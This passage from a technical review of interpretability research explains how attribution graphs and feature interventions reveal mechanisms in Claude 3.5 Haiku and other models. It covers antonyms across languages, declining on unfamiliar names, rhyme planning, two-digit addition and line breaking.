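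Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. In all three graphs, features for smallness are active on the word itself, and features for the idea of an antonym are active in the middle layers at the last position of the prompt. Together they lead to features that promote words for "large" in many languages. Other features track the language, including some that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text. These language features activate features that promote "large" in the right language.

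The groups that Lindsey and colleagues label multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without influencing the answer, so the lower figure better measures how much of the circuit the three prompts share. Pruning may account for part of the gap, since a feature just above the cut-off in one graph can fall just below it in another.

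Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism comes from editing each of the three parts separately.

To change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt that asks for a synonym of "small". The English antonym prompt then produced "little", the French one the beginning of "minuscule", and the Chinese one a word for "tiny", so features from an English prompt changed the operation in all three languages. But in every language, the output changed only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the published examples use six times.

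To change the operand, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the size features on the word "small" with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". The outputs became "cold" in English, the first letter of "froid" in French, and the word for "cold" in Chinese. This edit needed only 1.5 times normal activation, less than the synonym swap did, so it is the better evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

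To change the language of the answer, the researchers replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language, again at six times normal activation. The answer kept its meaning each time, but the English prompt now gave it in Chinese, the French prompt in English ("big") and the Chinese prompt in French ("grand").

The graphs for three other sets of translated prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, also share a core of features across languages. These shared features make up only 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths run through them, so in some graphs most of the influence takes other routes. The overlap between languages is larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model 18L.

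English has a special position even within the shared mechanism. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct links to "large" and "big" than to the equivalents in other languages. The features for an English quotation mark mostly work by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English, and add little direct support for English words. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

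The original graphs do not explain the central step from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to produce this step by changing where attention heads attend, but the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that covers this step. To arrive at its attention pattern, a head first computes a score for each pair of positions. One is the position that receives information, the query, and the other is a position it might draw on, the key. In a standard attention layer the score is

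score = x_queryᵀ W x_key

where the x's are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Sparse autoencoders approximate each stream as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum as well, with one term for each pair of features:

score ≈ Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ), summed over features i at the query and j at the key

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the activations of the two features, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. The full sum also has terms for constants and for the autoencoders' errors. A large term identifies a pair of features that makes the head attend from one position to the other.

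On the French prompt, a limited set of heads is responsible for the step from "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the probability of "grand" fell considerably, and the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the idea that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, and that the word "contraire" in the prompt activates them.

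The method uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also breaks down the attention score for each position separately, although the attention pattern depends on how the scores of all positions compare.

### Familiar names

A language model that has learned to continue text will usually guess when it lacks a fact. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball", although Batkin is invented. When a user asks in the chat format, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", the model replies with an apology and an explanation that it has no record of him. The first word of the apology, "I", has a probability of 99.7%. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents the guess.

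"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features, which are active in texts where an assistant says that it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that are active on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate this group, so the model declines by default and does not first need to detect a gap in its knowledge. "Unknown name" features also activate the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the prompt asks which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, sports features promote the names of sports, but the path that promotes an apology is stronger.

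If the model declines by default, something must stop it from declining when it knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answers with "Basketball", and compared the two graphs. In the Jordan graph, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which are active on questions about things the model is likely to know. Both the Jordan features and the "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders found features for known and unknown entities and showed that they affect whether a model answers.

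The interventions on the two prompts had these results:

| Prompt | Change | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | "known answer" boosted to 5× | "Chess", 51% |
| Batkin | "unknown name" suppressed to −20× | "Chess", 88% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" suppressed to −10× | "Chess", 39% |
| Jordan | "known answer" suppressed to −20× | an opening bracket, 91%, before words such as "Hypothetical" |
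| Jordan | "can't answer" boosted to 20× | "I", the start of a refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | "unknown name" boosted to 20× | "Basketball", 99% |

Five of these results fit the circuit, at least roughly, but the last contradicts it. In the graph, "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features, so boosting the "unknown name" features should make the model decline to answer about Jordan. But the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt, and even stronger boosts broke the model's output before they produced a refusal.

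The failed prediction involves the "unknown name" features, the group whose label has the weakest support. The texts that activate these features show only that they respond to surnames. Lindsey and colleagues chose the label because of the features' place in the graph, so both the label and the failed prediction depend on the graph being right. However, suppressing the same features removed the refusal on the Batkin prompt. Perhaps the model refuses only when these features are active and nothing else, such as the Jordan features, suppresses "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues say the transcoder's mechanism may differ from the model's own in this case, and report that such failures are uncommon in their case studies. They also note that most of the interventions on these prompts had to be very strong, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

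The same circuit may explain some false answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, the model declined. The "known answer" features were inactive on the Batson prompt. Boosting them to five times produced a vague description of his work without a title, and boosting them to fifteen times produced an invented book, "The Batson Principle".

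On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model stopped naming the wrong paper and asked for more context. They suggest that recognising the name switched off the model's default refusal, although the model was not sure of an answer.

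The interventions support this account, but two details complicate it. On the Batkin prompt, the "known answer" features reached 28% of their level for Jordan and the model still declined to answer, so weak activity in these features is not enough to produce an answer. In one longer transcript, the model later corrects itself and names a paper that Karpathy did write. It evidently had a right answer available, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole reason for the error.

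Lindsey and colleagues caution that the circuit may not reflect self-knowledge, since the model may only be guessing from the familiarity of a name. The Karpathy case fits this reading, because a familiar name suggests that the model can recall something about a person but is weak evidence that it can name one of that person's papers.

### Rhymes

The last of the four prompts begins a rhyming couplet with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When the model picks the most likely token at each step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of that line without regard to the rhyme and chosen a rhyming word only at the end, or it might have chosen the word beforehand and built the line towards it. Anthropic says its researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

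The graph for the word "rabbit" surprised the researchers. On the token "it" at the end of the first line, features for the rhyming sound are active. They activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the next token, the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features are ordinary word features, which are also active when the model reads the word. They look like a plan here because they are active at the line break and influence the word that ends the second line.

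Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features at the line break. In one set of experiments, they kept the second line as far as "starving" and let the model supply only the ending. In another, they let it write the whole line afresh, 500 times for each change:

| Change at the line break | Ending after "starving" | Last word of a new line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
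| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73% |
| Suppress the rhyme, add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The results in the middle column separate the two requirements on the word, that it fit the sentence and that it rhyme. After "like a starving", the word should name something that can starve, and when the rhyme is changed to "ee", the model still produces animals, but ones that fit the new sound. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme features without adding others, the most likely completions were "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the sentence but do not rhyme with "grab it".

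The right-hand column shows that "rabbit" was only one of several possible endings, and not the most common. It also qualifies the study's best-known result, that suppressing "rabbit" changes the model's most likely line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which makes "habit" look like the model's second choice. Across 500 lines, suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" less common and "it" more common.

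This counts as planning only if the features also affect the words before the rhyme, since a feature that only helped to choose the last word could be a kind of reminder. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced a graph for "like", several words earlier. There, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, and these promote "like". The change to "a powerful habit" supports this link, because the comparison disappears along with "rabbit". The example with "green" is stronger evidence, because nothing in the first line suggests that word and it doesn't rhyme. The model still wrote lines that lead up to it, such as one about "the garden's green".

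Lindsey and colleagues also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at each token in turn, and "green" became likely only when they did so at the line break. This is a useful control, because an intervention that made "green" more likely in general should also have worked at other positions, and probably best near the end of the line.

To test more than one couplet, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line listed as a success ends with "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" features seem to represent the word's meaning as well as its sound and spelling.

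This experiment measures how readily the model follows an artificial plan, not how often it plans unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not have planned in those poems. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also do not explain how the model chooses one candidate when several are active at the line break.

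### Parallel pathways and default circuits

In these studies, several mechanisms often contribute to the same output. "Dallas" influences "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". On the antonym prompts, largely separate paths determine the answer's meaning and its language. On the Batkin prompt, a path to a sport competes with a path to an apology. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated.

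Parallel paths can hide the effect of an intervention. If the model gives the same answer after researchers suppress a group of features, that group may still be part of the normal mechanism, with another path compensating for its loss. Parallel paths are also a reason to trace a graph before testing a particular hypothesis. A researcher who looked only for the middle step in the Dallas prompt would find it and might never notice the shortcut.

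The other pattern is the default circuit, which is active unless something inhibits it. The "can't answer" features are one example, and the "unknown name" features, which mark a name as unfamiliar until other features inhibit them, are probably another. Defaults are hard to see in a single graph, because a graph shows the features that are active on a prompt. In the Jordan graph, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and Lindsey and colleagues discovered why only by comparing it with the Batkin prompt. They note that finding a suitable pair of prompts is often inconvenient, so they may have missed other defaults.

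### What selected cases can show

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". A single well-tested prompt is enough to show that a mechanism exists. One couplet is enough to show that a model trained to predict the next token can prepare a word in advance, which one could reasonably have doubted before the rhyme study. The capital swaps likewise show that the model can do more than recite sentences about Dallas.

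Examples like these can't show how common a mechanism is, because Lindsey and colleagues chose them for being successful. Their tools gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the cases where they had learned something interesting. Short prompts with famous places and common words are overrepresented, since the transcoder is more likely to have features for these. If the model handles obscure cities in a messier way, this selection would probably miss it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this limit and make no claims beyond the prompts they studied.

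To learn how common a mechanism is, researchers have to choose the prompts before they see the results. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for the capital question in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model. They wrote 100 two-step prompts, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled and grouped the features in each graph, so the researchers did not have to pick out readable cases by hand. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, the features were there but it missed them. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had answered wrongly.

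The middle step is therefore normal for questions of this type in Gemma-2-2B. This makes it more plausible that Dallas is a typical case in Claude 3.5 Haiku too, but establishing that would require a count in that model. The result also doesn't show how often a shortcut operates alongside the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier research on other models that found two-step recall on some prompts but not others.

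In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the rhyme study. They point out that its evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. Using a simpler technique that needs no transcoder, they found signs of planning in 23 open-weight models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 as the model completed a couplet, the text described a plan to end the line with "rabbit". This single example does not show how often models plan rhymes, but it adds some evidence from a more recent Claude model, using a method that does not share the particular weaknesses of attribution graphs.

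## Adding two-digit numbers: a study of every input

Nobody can list all the texts on which a "Texas" feature might be active, so its label always depends on a sample. Two-digit addition has few enough inputs that Ameisen and colleagues could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Claude 3.5 Haiku got every sum right, and 18L got 98.6% of them right.

The researchers wrote each sum in the form "calc: 36+59=", because 18L does much better with the prefix. They recorded how active each feature was on the equals sign, where the model has processed both numbers and must produce the answer. For this task, these recordings describe each feature completely.

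### Reading an operand plot

Ameisen and colleagues display these recordings as operand plots, following the heatmaps of single neurons that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. An operand plot is a square of 100 × 100 cells, one for each sum. One axis gives the first number, the other gives the second, and the shading shows how active the feature is. The pattern shows what the feature responds to:

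| Pattern | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe parallel to an axis | Rough size of one number | near 57 |
| Stripes parallel to an axis, ten cells apart | Last digit of one number | ends in 9 |
| One patch | Rough size of both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 |
| A grid of dots, ten cells apart | Last digits of both numbers | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| One diagonal band | Rough size of the sum | sum near 92 |
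| Diagonal lines, ten cells apart | Last digit of the sum | sum ends in 5 |

Sums with the same answer lie on a diagonal because adding one to the first number and taking one from the second leaves the total unchanged, as in 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57.

The plots exposed several mistakes in the researchers' own labels. Working only from passages of text, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A 5 comes next in both cases, but the operand plots are clearly different. A feature for 6 plus 9 covers 100 of the 10,000 sums, or 200 if it responds to the digits in either order, while a feature for sums ending in 5 covers 1,000. The researchers also confused rough-size features of different widths. They could not tell whether some features were specific to a few inputs or only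 looked that way because those inputs were common in their texts.

They expect such errors to be worse in less orderly subjects, such as refusing requests, which involves dozens of similar features. The labels in the studies of capitals and unfamiliar names could be wrong in the same way, and no plot of every input exists to check them against.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has these steps:

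1. On the tokens "36" and "59", features represent each number in several ways: its exact value, its last digit and its rough size.
2. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where it activates "add" features. Each of these responds to only one of the numbers, for example "add something near 57" or "add something ending in 9".
3. The "add" features activate lookup-table features, which respond to a combination of both numbers. One responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and another to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.
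4. The lookup-table features activate sum features, which respond to a property of the answer. The rough combination leads to "the sum is near 92", and the combination of last digits leads to "the sum ends in 5".
5. The sum features together activate a feature for sums ending in 95 and promote the output "95".

The graph therefore has a rough-size path, a last-digit path, and a third path of intermediate precision. No single path determines the answer. Twenty possible answers end in 5, from 5 to 195, and several numbers are near 92. Together, the paths single out one answer if the size estimate is precise enough. For example, if the model places the sum between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

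This arrangement makes carrying unnecessary. In the method that schools teach, 6 + 9 gives 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1, and cannot finish the tens before the ones. The rough-size path estimates the whole sum, including whatever the ones contribute, so the two paths can run in parallel. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model nevertheless outputs an explanation in which it carried the 1. The last-digit path is more familiar because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model has memorised the single-digit addition table, as many people have.

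### Why a sum takes more than one step

Ameisen and colleagues prove that a feature for "the sum is 5" cannot read the sum directly from the equals sign, even if that position already has information about both numbers. The lookup-table features provide an intermediate step.

Suppose a feature receives its input directly from the two numbers. Its pre-activation is then a part that depends on the first number, a part that depends on the second, and a constant:

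h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Now take two sums, x + y and z + w, and exchange their second numbers. The same parts appear on both sides, so

h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)

If the feature is active on both original sums, both terms on the left are above its threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too, and the feature must be active on x + w or z + y. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

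A single step can produce a feature for all sums above 90, but not one for a band of sums or a particular sum. For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active on at least one of these, although their sums are 4 and 6. The same argument rules out a feature for sums near 92, since 10 + 82 and 82 + 10 become 10 + 10 and 82 + 82.

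A feature whose plot is a grid of dots passes the test. A feature that is active whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29. Exchanging their second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which have the same endings, so it is active for these too. The model can therefore form such features in one step and combine them into a sum feature in the next. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, so ten grids of 100 dots make up the 1,000 inputs that a "sum ends in 5" feature should cover. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the feature in this circuit is active for 6 and 9 in either order, which is harder to achieve. Exchanging the second numbers of 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 gives 6 + 6 and 9 + 9, so a feature that is active for the first two but not the last two fails the test and has to draw on earlier features.

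The proof assumes that attention patterns and normalisation do not vary with the numbers, and that a unit applies its threshold to a sum of inputs. Neurons in some models, including the open-weight Llama family, instead compute two sums, pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the results. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so such a neuron can be positive on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A transcoder feature still obeys the constraint, so a lookup-table feature in a graph for such a model could be a step that the transcoder needs but the model does not.

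### Interventions on one sum

Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the whole last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. Constrained patching guarantees part of this pattern, so the model's answers are better evidence.

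With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model output 98 with high confidence. The 9 in the tens place is still right, as expected if the rough-size path is working. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, so the model seems to have added the 9 to itself in the absence of the 6. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to 6 and output 92, but it output 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating "such numerology" skeptically.

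Both results support the idea that the paths are separate, because the tens digit stays the same each time and the last digit changes. They don't support a rule for which wrong digit appears, and there may not be one. Setting "ends in 6" to a negative value differs from removing the 6.

Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 plus 9 spread the model's answers over a range of 5. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range. We would expect this if the model still has an estimate of the sum but has lost the exact ending. A range of 5 is also narrow enough that the last digit would determine the answer.

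The evidence is complete in one respect only. The operand plots cover all 10,000 sums, whereas these interventions concern a single sum.

### Global weights

To see whether other sums use the same circuit, Ameisen and colleagues turned from attribution graphs to connections that do not depend on the prompt. These are the virtual weights of the attribution graphs, without the routes through attention heads:

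V(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ e(t), summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's

As before, d(s,ℓ) is what the source writes to layer ℓ, and e(t) is the direction the target responds to. V is the same for every prompt, so it can serve as a global weight, a connection that describes the replacement model in general.

The difficulty is that millions of features write to the same residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, even if they are never active together. This is called interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features in 18L over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token, so those connections couldn't influence what the model did on that text.

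One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V(s→t) × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E is the average over many tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections this way removed many that made no sense, but it also makes some tiny weights look important. When one feature reliably inhibits another, the connection disappears from the ranking because the two are never active together.

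For addition, a simpler remedy is to consider only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections between these features make sense given the operand plots of the two features they link. "Add" features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8. Some features also promote outputs directly. The feature for 6 plus 9 promotes outputs ending in 5, and rough-size features promote answers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

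This makes it likely that the circuit for 36 + 59 is an instance of a general one. It doesn't rule out that the model memorised some sums, because a feature that stored a single sum would be active on only one prompt and the filter would remove it. The weights also belong to the replacement model and leave out everything attention heads contribute.

### Heuristics, clocks and graphs

Other researchers have explained addition differently, mostly by studying open-weight models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the long-standing question of whether language models calculate by an algorithm or by matching patterns.

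Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many unrelated rules that each slightly raise the score of the right answer. They studied individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on all four arithmetic operations. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to give correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple condition. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, although it required only a 60% overlap between the rule and the neuron's activity.

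Their interventions support this. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, so other rules evidently made up for much of the loss. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that did not apply. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes do not come from a lack of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

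Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the model represents a number by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 360° × a/T. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with period 100, the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95.

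The circle with period 100 would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error changes the answer. With a period of 10 they are 36° apart, and with a period of 2, which separates odd from even, they are 180° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line for size, describe the numbers well. They call this combination a helix. It has nine terms:

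helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fixed matrix that places the nine terms in the residual stream. To test whether GPT-J, an older open-weight model, uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity on that number's token. Inserting the model's actual activity for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.3 points at the best layer. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.2 points, and inserting a fit that used powers of *a* instead of circles raised it by 3.1. So the helix contains most of the information about the number that the model needs.

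They also found that MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for a + b, and that later layers turn it into the answer. They did not find out how the MLP layers combine the two helices, the step that would make this a clock. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

The identity requires multiplying a function of *a* by a function of *b*, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication in the model.

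In all of these accounts, the MLP layers compute partial information about the answer in parallel at the last token, and the pieces together determine one number. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, and some have operand plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. Waves can also combine to form a heuristic. For example, "the sum ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, so a wave with period 10 captures it roughly, but that wave is still at 81% of its full height for sums ending in 4 or 6. Adding a wave with period 2, which is high for odd numbers and low for even ones, rules out those sums.

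Two disagreements remain. First, some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not fit a description in waves, such as those that promote numbers beginning with 9 or 95, and one that promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, 360 and multiples of 100. Second, Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku build on one another in what Ameisen and colleagues call a "graph of heuristics". The graph fits the parallelogram constraint better, because a unit that adds up its inputs needs an intermediate step to represent a sum. I think whether to call such a graph an algorithm is partly a matter of words.

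In later work, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models work digit by digit, with separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. They tested this by transferring one group's activity from one sum to another. For example, when the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 replaced its activity in 347 + 231 = 578, the answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, such transfers produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were between 15% and 33.5%. These results are for the best of several selection thresholds. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in each layer of the smaller model.

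This account conflicts with the rough-size path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimates the whole sum rather than its tens digit. Sums with a carry are the natural place to compare the two accounts, because the tens digit then depends on the ones digits. Baeumel and colleagues excluded these sums from their main experiments, but they conclude from a supplementary experiment that the same mechanisms handle carries.

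Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the neurons to the clock in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer, whose activity rises and falls with the sum at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle that shares its period, and the contributions to each circle add up to an arrow that points at the answer. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers, as the clock account predicts.

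Each of these neurons multiplies two sums, so they could supply the products in the trigonometric identity. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, each factor responds to one of the two numbers in about 17 of the 28 neurons. On plain addition, both factors respond to both numbers, which makes the calculation harder to interpret.

One common argument for the clock relies on peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a model's number embeddings, from which researchers often infer that the model uses periodic representations. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these peaks in every system they examined, and even in the raw frequencies with which numbers occur in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. A simple classifier could usually recover a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings but did no better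 than chance with the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10. The peaks alone are therefore weak evidence, and the case for the clock depends on interventions such as those of Kantamneni and Tegmark and of Feucht and colleagues.

### Addition outside arithmetic problems

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that are not arithmetic problems. One is a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period begins at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so the next number is 45. Another is a column of costs that rises by about $9,000 a row, from $26,880 in one row to $35,820 in the next.

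The feature is also active just before the year in academic citations. One such citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. The publication year is the year before the founding plus the volume number (1959 + 36 = 1995). In the graph for this citation, five of the features from ordinary sums combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

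Suppressing the feature for 6 plus 9 changed the model's predicted year, mostly through the sum features. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This swap is better evidence for the label than the suppressions on 36 + 59, because the label implies a specific wrong digit, 8, and the model produced it. It is still unknown how the model detects that a citation calls for addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

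A sum is sometimes only an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its graph contains features for 4 plus 5 that promote the output "9", which would be wrong here. Together with features that recognise the type of expression, they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model reuses the same lookup-table features in many circuits, while other features determine what happens to the result.

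Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred activity in the other direction, the model completed a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the transferred activity produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

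Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found a small set of neurons that contributes to all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. The neurons evidently carry the answer in a form that works in all three formats. However, a simple classifier can already read the answer from these layers, so the copied activity may just have supplied the correct answer, and the result does not show that the failed run used these neurons to calculate.

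## Breaking lines at a fixed width: a study of features and geometry

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. It uses text that a program can wrap at any chosen width, labelling each token with its exact distance from the start of the line. Unlike the two-digit sums that Ameisen and colleagues tested in full, the possible texts are too many to test exhaustively.

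Many documents in a model's training text, including source code, email archives and court rulings, have lines limited to a fixed width. To predict such a document, the model has to predict its newlines, the tokens that end a line. A person can see how close a line is to the margin, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters a token has or how wide the lines are.

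For their main dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the newlines from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a set number of characters. They used limits from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

The study's main examples are two prompts with a limit of 50 characters. One ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. In the other prompt, the atomic number is 50, and a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the model should write the word. The two unfinished lines are equally long, so the model has to anticipate the next word to make the right choice.

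The model also has to infer the line-width limit. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would bring it to 53. This shows only that the limit is at least 49 and below 53. On the aluminum prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the newline a probability of 79%.

The attribution graph for this prompt has three main stages:

1. Information about token lengths adds up to features for the current character count and, on newline tokens, for the width of the line that has just ended.
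2. The count and width features activate features for the number of characters remaining.
3. These combine with features for the planned next word, such as "say aluminum", and activate features that promote a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues built the graph from a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features. They then looked for a simpler description of each stage.

### Ten features along one curve

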